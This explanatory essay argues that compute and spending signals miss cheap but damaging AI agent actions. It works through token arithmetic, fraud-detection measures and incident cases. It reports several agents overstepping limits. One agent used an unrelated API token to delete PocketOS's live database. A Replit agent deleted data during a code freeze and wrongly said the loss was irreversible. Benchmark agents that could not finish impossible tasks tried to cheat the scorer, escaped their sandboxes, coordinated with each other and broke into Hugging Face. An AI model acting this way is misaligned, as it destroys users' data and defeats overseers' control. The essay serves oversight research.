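# Why compute and cost signals miss cheap but catastrophic AI actions

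## What compute and cost signals measure

Governments, AI companies and the businesses that use AI cannot examine everything an AI system does, so many of them use cost signals to decide what to examine. A cost signal is a measure of the resources used, whether computing power, text or money. For example, a law may apply only to models that took more than a certain amount of computing power to train, and a company may get an alert when an account spends far more than usual. A trigger is the condition that starts a legal duty, a review or a block.

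Cost signals are convenient because they are plain numbers that someone has usually already recorded for billing, but an action's cost may have little to do with the damage it does. A program that already holds the password to a company's database can delete the database with one line of text, and the line is the same length whether the database holds test data or a hospital's only patient records. Whether oversight based on resource use can catch an action that uses almost no resources and does great damage depends on what the signals count and on what "great damage" means.

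### Models, tokens and agents

The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models, which produce text and computer code. A model is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Developers train it with a procedure that gradually adjusts the parameters using a large amount of data. Running the finished model is called inference. The model takes in and produces text in small pieces called tokens. *How much energy does ChatGPT use*, an analysis by the computing-trends research group Epoch AI, gives an average of about three-quarters of a word per token for OpenAI's models. Providers count tokens and charge for them.

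An agent is a model that acts on other systems through tools, over many steps, with little human direction, whereas a chatbot's answer does nothing until a person acts on it. To use a tool, the agent makes a tool call, which is a short written command that ordinary software carries out, such as reading a file, sending an email or deleting a database. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a broader definition of an agent that includes any AI system with tools for taking actions, however closely a person supervises it.

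### Three different costs

The costs of making the model, running a whole task, and taking the one step that does the damage differ by many powers of ten, but they are easy to confuse.

The developer pays to make a model before anyone uses it. This stage is usually measured by training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed, which is stated in FLOP per second. One NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. Training a recent model at the frontier of capability takes around 10^26 FLOP, according to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. One A100 would need more than half a million weeks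 to do that much. Training compute also excludes most of the developer's spending, since experiments and unreleased models take many times as much again.

A task's total usage runs from the first request to the last tool call. It can be measured in inference compute (the FLOP used to run the model), tokens or money, and it varies widely between tasks. Simon P. Couch, a heavy user of the coding agent Claude Code, estimated a daily bill of $15 to $20, which he equated to about 4,400 typical chatbot queries (reported in Willison, 2026). At the high end, Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can work on an engineering problem for days and direct more than a thousand subagents (agents that each take on part of the job).

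The damaging step is one tool call within the task, and it may be twenty tokens long. The model's bill doesn't include the computing needed to carry out the command. Deleting a database, for example, uses computing on the database owner's server.

The oversight scheme determines which of these costs an overseer sees. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer has legal duties, such as testing its model and reporting on it. The regulator learns how much compute the developer used to train the model, and that figure is the same for every action the model takes.

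Anomaly detection means flagging activity because it is statistically unusual. When the statistic is tokens or spending, it is totaled over whole tasks or accounts, so one step that uses few tokens or little money barely changes the total on an otherwise ordinary day.

Deployment monitoring means examining what a model in use reads, writes and does, and judging whether any of that is harmful. A human or automated reviewer can then judge a damaging step by its content, regardless of how much compute or money it took.

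Heim and Koessler acknowledge that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but they defend compute thresholds as an initial filter, an easy way to identify models that deserve testing. A threshold can do that job well and still provide no information about a particular tool call.

The cost of a task can also be hard to observe. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests from its business customers' agents into sessions, so it may have a record of every tool call without knowing which calls belong to the same task. The customer, who built the agent, is better placed to add up the calls for each task.

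### The arithmetic

Two approximations are standard:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains where the 6 comes from. Passing one token forward through a model takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. Inference needs only the forward pass, so its multiplier is 2.

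The word "active" is there because many models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only active parameters in the training formula as well.

The formulas are rough but good enough for this purpose. The European Commission (2025) gives the training formula in its guidelines for AI developers and applies it to a small model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which yields 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission asks developers for estimates accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues checked the formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, and got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP from a detailed calculation. Errors of that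 size would matter to a developer just under a legal threshold, but not to a comparison between training and a single step, which differ by a factor of billions.

Take a model with 100 billion active parameters, which is Epoch AI's deliberately high guess for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Suppose it writes 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. That takes

2 × 10^11 × 10^3 = 2 × 10^14 FLOP.

A training run at the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP uses fifty billion times as much compute as the thousand tokens. Ostrovsky notes that if everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, a frontier training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 400 million years. At the same rate, the thousand tokens would take about seven hours.

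The step is also small in dollar terms. Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens that Claude Fable 5.2 writes and $8 per million that it reads, so a thousand tokens cost four cents to write and less than one cent to read. Couch's daily bill would cover roughly four or five hundred such steps. A twenty-token command costs less than a tenth of a cent to write. The model may have far more or far fewer than 100 billion active parameters, so the price and the FLOP figure are separate illustrations.

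The simple formula understates the compute used by a step deep in a long task. By then the agent carries a long record of what it has done, and the formula omits the work of relating each token to the ones before it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) adds a term for this work, part of which grows with the square of the prompt's length. Epoch AI estimates that a typical query uses about 0.3 watt-hours of electricity and one with a 100,000-token input uses almost 40, over a hundred times as much. But even a hundred times the compute in the example is only one part in five hundred million of the training run. Reading those 100,000 tokens afresh would cost 80 cents at Anthropic's rate, or two cents if the provider has them stored from the previous step.

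Inference as a whole can use more compute than training. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues add the training and inference formulas together to get a model's lifetime compute, which implies that inference overtakes training once users have run about three times as many tokens through the model as the developer trained it on. They think frontier models often go well past that point. A regulator could therefore count inference compute too, but the large total would cover billions of separate uses, and a single damaging one would be too small a share to notice.

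### What counts as harm

The size of a harm depends on how badly it hurts each victim, how many victims there are, and whether anyone can undo the effects. For harm that has not happened yet, probability also matters. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) treats risk as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. In its example, the risk from an explosion at a chemical plant is greater if many people live nearby. The paper calls an event that causes actual harm an incident and one that could plausibly have led to harm a hazard. Near misses, which did little damage but could have done much more, count as hazards.

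Reversibility is easy to overlook. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects at acceptable cost and in time. The time limit matters a good deal. A company with a fresh backup can recover from a deleted database in an afternoon, but if restoring the backup takes three weeks and the company cannot trade in the meantime, the same deletion may put it out of business.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare, and most are probably harmless. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 calls. The figure is an estimate because a Claude model labeled each call in isolation. Anthropic also cautions that a single error among the rare high-risk actions can have significant consequences.

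Severe harm cripples the person or organisation it affects. Catastrophic harm is larger, involving mass casualties or losses of around a billion dollars or more. This threshold is close to the one in California's 2025 law on frontier models, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Under that law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve particular kinds of conduct, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but comparing harm with cost requires only the size of the harm.

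Other scales use different thresholds. Perset and Aranda call an incident "serious" if it causes even one death, and a "disaster" if it disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. A firm that loses all its data has suffered severe harm, but that is not a catastrophe on either scale.

Most documented AI incidents do no more than severe harm. In the AI Incident Database's older *CSETv0* ratings, for which two annotators rated each case, 46 incidents have negligible harm, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, with 16 unclear. These counts are a weak guide to how often agents do damage, because the database mixes very different technologies, from self-driving cars to chatbots. Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech told TIME that this makes trends very hard to see. The counts do bear on what incidents can prove. An agent that wipes out a small firm's data is good evidence that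 a step costing a few cents can do severe harm, but weaker evidence that such a step can do catastrophic harm, because that depends on what the same few tokens would have done with access to a bigger system.

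## What incidents show about cost and damage

AI agents have deleted live business databases with commands that cost less than a cent to write. An expensive intrusion by hundreds of agents and two failures of ordinary automation show how widely this pattern of low cost and serious damage applies.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was angry with his suppliers when he wrote it, but he published the exact command, and Railway, the cloud company that stored the data, later published the same one.

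The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a mismatched login credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. For that it needed an API token, a string of characters that gives one program permission to use another. (These are unrelated to the tokens that models read and write.) The agent found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says the company didn't know it could also delete storage.

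The agent then sent one command, which deleted the live customer database. Railway's system did not prompt for confirmation. Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too. Crane says this took nine seconds.

Nobody has published what the command cost, but its length allows an estimate. The command is a little over 200 characters long, including about 36 each for the full API token and the volume's identifier. Models tend to split code and random strings into tokens of two or three characters, so the command was probably 70 to 110 tokens. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model, writing 100 tokens costs 0.4 cents. The agent also had to read its record of the task, and it may have written some reasoning first. Even if it read 100,000 tokens afresh and wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the step would cost less than a dollar at those prices.

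The next day was a Saturday, and people arrived to pick up cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, which got the firms working again but without the reservations and accounts added since then. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered it, apparently in full, by Monday, April 27. The incident record in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss but doesn't mention the recovery. That summary is AI-generated, and its 30-hour figure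 seems to come from Crane's post, where it refers to how long he had been waiting for an answer. PocketOS suffered severe harm for a weekend, but the recovery undid most of it.

Crane and Railway disagree about the causes. Crane says every Railway token carries full powers. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens already existed but concedes that the setup process made the broadest one the easiest to create. He also says that Railway keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer, and that the command had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane also blames Cursor because it advertises guardrails against destructive commands. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

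When Crane asked the agent to explain its actions, it listed the safety rules it had broken. This "confession" is weak evidence about the cause. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, and that agents can tend to say what pleases the user.

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer had made the same type of call. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes deleting the wrong one of two volumes on April 13 and asks for any restore point. A Railway employee replied that deletion by this route was immediate and permanent. The thread later closed for inactivity, with no recovery on record. If Abdelwahab is right about the disaster backups, Railway may have had a copy of that data too. Whether a deletion is reversible may therefore depend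 on how hard the host looks for a copy, and perhaps on how publicly the customer complains. In the PocketOS case, Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive on social media within ten minutes. Railway has since made all such deletions reversible for 48 hours.

### Replit, Amazon and smaller cases

Replit is a service that builds software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 its agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing in the live system should change. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

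The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed months of work in seconds and that he could not reverse the deletion. "Months" seems inconsistent with the timeline in Tom's Hardware, where Lemkin discovers the loss on the ninth day of his experiment. The claim about reversal was wrong; Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature and had his data back within about a day. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. An agent's description of the damage it has done is evidently not a good measure of the actual damage.

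The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's July 17 post, in which he reported $607.70 in extra charges over three and a half days, on top of a $25 monthly plan, and more than $200 for the previous day alone. He expected to reach $8,000 a month at that rate and was not annoyed. A spending alert would have gone off that week while the agent was building what he wanted, and he had already seen the charges and carried on. He announced the deletion the next day. The cost of the deletion itself is unknown, but a database command was almost certainly a tiny part of any day's charges.

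Amazon's outages involve much bigger systems, and the facts are much less clear. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, had an outage in December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes. Amazon attributes the outage to user error. In March 2026 the company held a meeting about a series of outages on its website and app. Internal documents had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but the reference disappeared before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it. It says its systems let an engineering team's mistake have a wider effect than it should have.

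Nolan gives no durations, losses or costs for any of these outages, so they can't be used to compare cost with damage. They do suggest that AI coding tools are changing systems that millions of people depend on. Even by Amazon's account, the system's reach determined the size of the outage.

Nolan also describes a smaller case with a clearer cause. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when the agent destroyed the live version, including a database with years of course data. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Amazon's support staff helped Grigorev recover the data, and he blamed himself for letting the agent make the changes without checks.

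A small loss can also be permanent. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, retells the story of a user who was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, and asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and tried to move each file there, which destroyed the files one by one. It could not restore them when the user asked. The user's original post is no longer online, so this account is second-hand. If it is accurate, a few files from an experiment were harder to recover than all of PocketOS's business data, because PocketOS's host had another copy.

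### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, involved an enormous amount of activity. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to cut them off from the internet and each other. Some of the benchmark's tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents that got stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.

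OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what followed, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had built. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

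The agents used exposed login credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face's internal systems between July 11 and 13. According to OpenAI's technical report, they gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The company rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, but it can't make the copied data secret again. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical account of the break-in, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents could presumably have done much more damage with the access they had, so the break-in was also a near miss. No published estimate puts the loss near the $1 billion threshold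 in California's law.

The published accounts don't include the cost of the attack, and OpenAI removed some quantities from the investigators' report. All the other evidence points to a high cost. OpenAI (2026) said the models had used "a substantial amount of inference compute" just to reach the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the incident mainly to agents using extreme amounts of reasoning effort. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their investigation alone used about $400,000 in API credits, around a hundred million times the estimated price of writing the PocketOS command.

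This case is weaker evidence for cost signals than it might seem. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the ExploitGym experiments, so a large bill was normal. Without knowing what such a run usually costs, we can't tell whether the spending would have looked unusual.

The people who noticed the activity relied on other evidence. On June 27, two weeks before the intrusion, a security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and decided not to stop it. On July 4, the agents generated so much activity that they knocked out the server that supplied their software packages. After an alert the next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. They shut it down and fixed the flaws they knew of, and the tests resumed on July 7. Server load measures resource use, so a resource signal did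 expose a serious problem before the intrusion, but the responders did not yet understand that the agents were working together.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself through a combination of several signals, using a system that sorts through security data with language models. The company announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's decisive alert, on July 19, was for unusual requests related to identities and permissions. A day later, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the agents to the break-in.

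Most of the known effort in this case went into gaining access, whereas the PocketOS agent found the access it needed in a file. After gaining access, a destructive command could have been as short as the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

### Two failures of ordinary automation

None of the AI cases came close to catastrophic harm. Two software failures, neither involving AI agents, are the best evidence of what one cheap automated step can do in a larger system.

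Knight Capital, a large US stock-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, fined the firm $12 million the following year. It found that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The update reactivated a disused function on that server, which then sent more than 4 million orders into the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight could not simply cancel the trades, so it had to get rid of billions of dollars in unwanted positions. It needed a $400 million rescue from investors to survive.

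The computing involved was trivial, so a cost signal would have been useless, but the number of orders was highly abnormal. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 automatic emails about an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The case is therefore weak evidence against anomaly detection that tracks the right statistic and prompts someone to respond.

The security company CrowdStrike caused a larger loss on July 19, 2024, when it sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start properly, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Parametrix, a cloud outage insurer, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. It modeled that figure rather than adding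 up actual bills, but even if the estimate were almost five times too high, the loss would still be catastrophic by the billion-dollar measure.

CrowdStrike routinely sent files like this one, and the update's cost and size were ordinary. The damage came from an error in its content and from the number of machines that loaded it automatically.

An agent with permission to release such an update could probably do it in about as many tokens as the PocketOS agent used. Companies may not give agents that permission, since they have good reason to guard a release system far more closely than PocketOS guarded its access token. No public case shows an agent causing a failure on this scale. But if the Financial Times report on Kiro is accurate, Amazon had already let an agent change part of the world's largest cloud business.

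### The cases compared

The costs below are for computing only. They leave out what people spent on building the systems and on cleaning up afterward.

| Case | Cost of the action | Time | Damage | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | About 0.4 cents to write the command; under $1 with reading and reasoning (estimates) | 9 seconds | Live database and backups gone; rental firms without three months of records | Host recovered the data within about three days |
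| Replit, July 2025 | Unknown for the deletion; the user's bill passed $200 on one day that week | Seconds, according to the agent | Records on over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | Rollback worked within about a day |
| Amazon, December 2025 and March 2026 | Unknown | Not in Nolan's account | Outages of a cloud service, the website and the app; AI's role in dispute | Not in Nolan's account |
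| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Unknown, but large | About three days for the intrusion, after weeks of earlier activity | Stolen credentials, private data and code | Partial: new credentials and rebuilt machines, but copied data stays copied |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Negligible | About 45 minutes | More than $460 million | Firm had to absorb the loss |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Negligible | 78 minutes until withdrawal | 8.5 million machines; about $5.4 billion (estimate) | Machines repairable, often by hand; lost business was not |

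Only one of the AI rows has a cost for the damaging step, and that figure is an estimate. Companies rarely publish token counts, and people who write about losing a database have more important details to report.

Which cases become known also depends on publicity. Crane invited reporters to contact him, and Lemkin was already posting about his experiment on social media. The Railway customer who lost a volume on April 13 got one reply on a support forum. A table like this one omits firms that lose data and keep quiet. It also omits agents that hit a spending limit before doing any damage, which would be successes for cost signals. News outlets are probably also more likely to cover a business wiped out in nine seconds than a slow and expensive failure. We therefore can't tell from these cases what share of harmful actions are cheap, or how often a spending limit helps.

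## Why cost and harm come apart

The argument that a cost trigger could miss most of the harm has four premises:

1. An action's harm depends largely on what the agent has access to, on the state of the world at the time, and on whether anyone can undo the effects.
2. The damaging step can be a tiny part of a task's cost.
3. A few events carry most of the total harm.
4. A cost trigger sends only expensive activity for review.

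All four premises could be true even if the harmful actions happened to be the expensive ones, and a cost trigger would then work well. So the argument shows only that a cost trigger *can* miss most of the harm. Whether it does depends on how strongly cost and harm are correlated.

### Access, circumstances and reversibility

Payment fraud is a good test of what harm depends on, because every fraud has a recorded value and sending a payment takes almost no computing, whatever the amount. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), from the European Union's banking authority and central bank, puts the average fraudulent bank transfer in 2024 at €2,155 and the average fraudulent card payment at €76. The loss depends on how much money the fraudster can reach, and the agencies suggest that spending limits, which are often lower for cards, may explain part of the gap between the two averages.

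Reversibility matters just as much. Pix, the instant payment system run by Brazil's central bank, completes a transfer in seconds, and the sender's bank cannot reverse it. If a victim reports fraud, the receiving bank blocks whatever is still in the account. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) reports that this process returned only about 9% of the money in accepted claims in 2025, mostly because the accounts no longer held enough. In one case from the central bank's training material, the first accounts in a fraud ring forwarded the money two to four minutes after receiving it, and the ring moved R$863,000 through four rounds of transfers in under five hours. The victims' chances of getting their money back depended on how soon the ring forwarded it, which nobody could have worked out from the cost of the original transfers.

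Access and spending are still somewhat related. A large bank probably spends more on agents than a corner shop does, and its agents can reach more money, so a mistake may well do the most harm in the accounts with the biggest bills. An overseer could use spending to decide which customers deserve attention, but it is much less useful for choosing among the thousands of actions inside one customer's account.

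### The damaging step and the rest of the task

The PocketOS deletion shows that the damaging step can be a tiny part of a task's cost. But a trigger based on total spending could still catch a cheap step inside an expensive task, depending on when the step occurs.

Suppose a company gets an alert when an agent's daily spending reaches $50, and the agent deletes the wrong database after spending $3. If the agent spends only $12 that day, nobody gets an alert. Even if it goes on to spend $60, the alert comes after the deletion, when it may help with recovery but can't prevent the loss. A spending alert can prevent harm only if the agent reaches the threshold before the damaging step, and its spending by then may be much lower than the final bill.

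Some harms need many expensive steps, as the Hugging Face break-in did. This is consistent with the premise, but it means the PocketOS pattern doesn't represent all harmful actions.

### A few events carry most of the harm

Nobody has good enough data to test this on AI agents, so the best evidence comes from cyber insurance. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to find more than 150 cyber events that each hit at least two organisations. They wanted to know whether the sizes follow a power law, a pattern in which multiplying an event's size by ten always divides its frequency by the same factor. The data were consistent with one:

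share of events of at least size x ∝ x^(−0.74)

An event ten times larger is then 10^0.74, or about 5.5, times rarer, so each tenfold band of sizes accounts for 10/5.5, or about 1.8, times the total loss of the band below it. When sizes span many bands, the top band accounts for about 45% of all losses and the top two for about 70%.

The estimate uses the number of victims as a substitute for economic losses, because Henderson and colleagues had no reliable figures for losses. Victim counts and losses don't match exactly. The attack on CDK Global, a software supplier to car dealers, was one of four billion-dollar events in the period but ranked only seventh by number of victims. A lognormal distribution, in which the probability of very large events falls faster than in a power law, fitted the data slightly better, but the difference was too small to show which distribution is right. The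 power law also becomes very uncertain beyond the range of past events. It implies an event a hundred times the size of the largest in the data about once every 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years.

Other data show the same pattern. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of people whose personal data was lost in each event. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) measures losses in money. In its database, 85% of events cost less than $2 million and 0.17% cost more than $1 billion. Out of 10,000 such events, the 17 largest would cost more than $17 billion in total, and the 8,500 smallest would cost less than that combined.

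A similar calculation isn't yet possible with AI incident records. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses a database of 1,498 AI incidents with severity ratings for ten kinds of harm. The ratings are ordinal, meaning that a higher number is worse by an unknown amount, so they can't be added up to find what share of the harm the worst incidents account for. The premise is plausible for AI agents because they work on the same computer systems that cyber insurers cover. But a mistaken deletion may not spread between companies the way a computer worm does, in which case the largest losses from agents would be less extreme.

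Harm doesn't have to be concentrated in a few events for the argument to hold. A trigger that doesn't measure harm misses the same share of it on average whether the harm is spread evenly or concentrated in one event. But when harm is concentrated, the average is a poor guide to any particular year, and the trigger is harder to evaluate because an overseer might wait a long time for the few events that would show whether it works.

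### Harm-weighted recall

The remaining premise, that a cost trigger sends only expensive activity for review, is true by definition. An overseer can set the cutoff so low that reviewers see nearly everything, but then the trigger saves almost no work. Companies can also combine cost with other signals, but the question here is how much a cost signal contributes by itself.

Harm-weighted recall is the share of total harm, rather than of harmful events, that a trigger catches. Let C be an action's cost, c the cutoff and H the harm the action does. Then

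harm-weighted recall = E[H × 1(C above c)] / E[H]

where E means the average over all actions, and 1(C above c) equals 1 if the cost is above the cutoff and 0 if it isn't. The top of the fraction is the average harm from flagged actions, with every unflagged action counted as zero. The formula is generous to the trigger, since it assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action they see and stop it in time.

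If C and H are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

E[H × 1(C above c)] = E[H] × P(C above c)

Dividing by E[H] leaves P(C above c), the share of actions flagged. An overseer who flags the most expensive 1% catches 1% of the harm on average, and would do just as well by picking 1% of actions at random. In general,

harm-weighted recall = P(C above c) + Cov(H, 1(C above c)) / E[H]

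where Cov, the covariance, is positive if flagged actions do more harm than average and negative if they do less. If harmful actions tend to be cheap, choosing by cost is worse than choosing at random.

Take a company whose agents carry out a million actions a day. Its cost trigger flags 1% of them, or 10,000. Ten actions a day are harmful, and each does $1 million of damage, for a total of $10 million. (These numbers are invented, and no real company would survive them for long.) The results depend on how much likelier a harmful action is than an average one to be above the cutoff:

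| Harmful actions are expensive | Share of harm caught | Average amount caught | Chance that all ten get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| As often as average | 1% | $100,000 | 90% |
| 20 times as often | 20% | $2 million | 11% |
| 50 times as often | 50% | $5 million | 0.1% |
| 100 times as often | 100% | $10 million | 0% |

The last column assumes that the ten actions are unrelated to each other. With no link between cost and harm, the trigger catches none of them on nine days out of ten. Even with a twentyfold link, which is strong by most standards, the 10,000 daily reviews find only two harmful actions on average, and $8 million of damage still gets through.

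There seems to be no published estimate of the real multiple for AI agents. An organisation could estimate its own by checking how many of the harmful actions it knows about were above the cutoff, but with a handful of cases the estimate would be very rough.

Suppose the same $10 million in damage came from ten actions, nine that did $100,000 each and one that did $9.1 million. A trigger that caught only the nine smaller actions would have a recall of 90% by number of events and 9% by harm.

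### How fraud teams count losses

Banks already make this distinction. *Value Detection Rate* (Dervovic, Amiri and Cashmore, 2023) describes how the payments industry judges its fraud checks by dividing the money in the frauds a check flags by the money in all frauds. This measure, the value detection rate, is harm-weighted recall, where the harm of a fraudulent payment is its value and the harm of an honest one is zero.

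A check that flagged every payment would score 100%, so the measure is useful only with a limit on how many payments staff can inspect. Dervovic and colleagues rank payments for inspection by the estimated probability of fraud times the amount. A $10,000 payment with a 2% chance of fraud scores 200, and a $50 payment with a 90% chance scores 45, so staff inspect the $10,000 payment first. On two public datasets, this ranking caught more stolen money than ranking by probability alone over a wide range of inspection limits.

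European fraud figures show how much the number of frauds can differ from the money involved. The EBA and ECB counted 19.6 million fraudulent payments in 2024, worth €4.2 billion. Card payments made up 17.06 million of these but only €1.3 billion of the value, while about 1.17 million bank transfers made up €2.5 billion. A system that stopped every card fraud and nothing else would stop 87% of the fraudulent payments but only 31% of the fraud by value.

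Improving one measure can even make the other worse. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested fraud detectors on 16,140 payments from a production system, 813 of them fraudulent. A language model that read each customer's recent payments caught 5.0 percentage points more of the frauds than a conventional statistical model, but 7.6 points less of the money involved, even though it blocked slightly more payments. It was much better at spotting a burst of 206 low-value frauds and worse on a set of 55 high-value ones. Without the measure weighted by money, the language model could have looked like a clear improvement. After the researchers added rules learned from past mistakes, the system beat the statistical model on both measures.

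Fraud teams know the amount of a payment before it goes through, but people overseeing AI agents have no similar figure for a command that deletes a file. Even for payments, the amount is an imperfect guide to harm, because a small payment can make a larger theft possible. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) notes that thieves may test a stolen card with one or two payments before making larger ones, and a system that considers only the amount may not flag those tests.

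Still, the amount of a payment at least measures the potential loss directly. A bank using the equivalent of a cost trigger would inspect payments according to how much electricity its servers used to process them.

### Catastrophes that are expensive to cause

The argument so far relies on the assumption that the agent is able to do harm. Defenders of cost signals can reply that causing a catastrophe, unlike deleting a database, may take a highly capable model, a long plan and many failed attempts, all of which use compute. If so, cost would be closely linked to catastrophic harm, and most of the low-cost accidents that cost signals miss would be survivable.

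A 2026 attack on HAWK is good evidence for this view. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. At the time of the attack, it was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a group of agents running Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

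The work had all the features that the objection predicts. The agents reviewed the research literature, reasoned at length and ran experiments. One agent rejected the key idea too early, and another found a way to make it work. The researcher in charge was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave project-management advice, so the expertise came from the model. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, says that the attack extends well-known tools and needs no fundamentally new mathematics. If that is right, much of the $100,000 paid for a thorough search. A second project, on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, cost about the same and produced a billion tokens.

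A compute threshold would plausibly cover a model this capable. A $100,000 bill is easy to notice if it comes from one person, but less so in a large company. Two thousand people who used Claude Code as heavily as Simon Couch, at $20 a day each, would spend $100,000 in the same 60 hours.

A high cost doesn't show that a project is dangerous, either. Both projects were legitimate research, and Anthropic says neither result affects any system in use. The attack on weakened AES needs so much data that nobody could carry it out. An overseer who investigated every $100,000 project would have found these two, but would still have had to judge from their content whether they were dangerous.

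### Discovering a method and using it again

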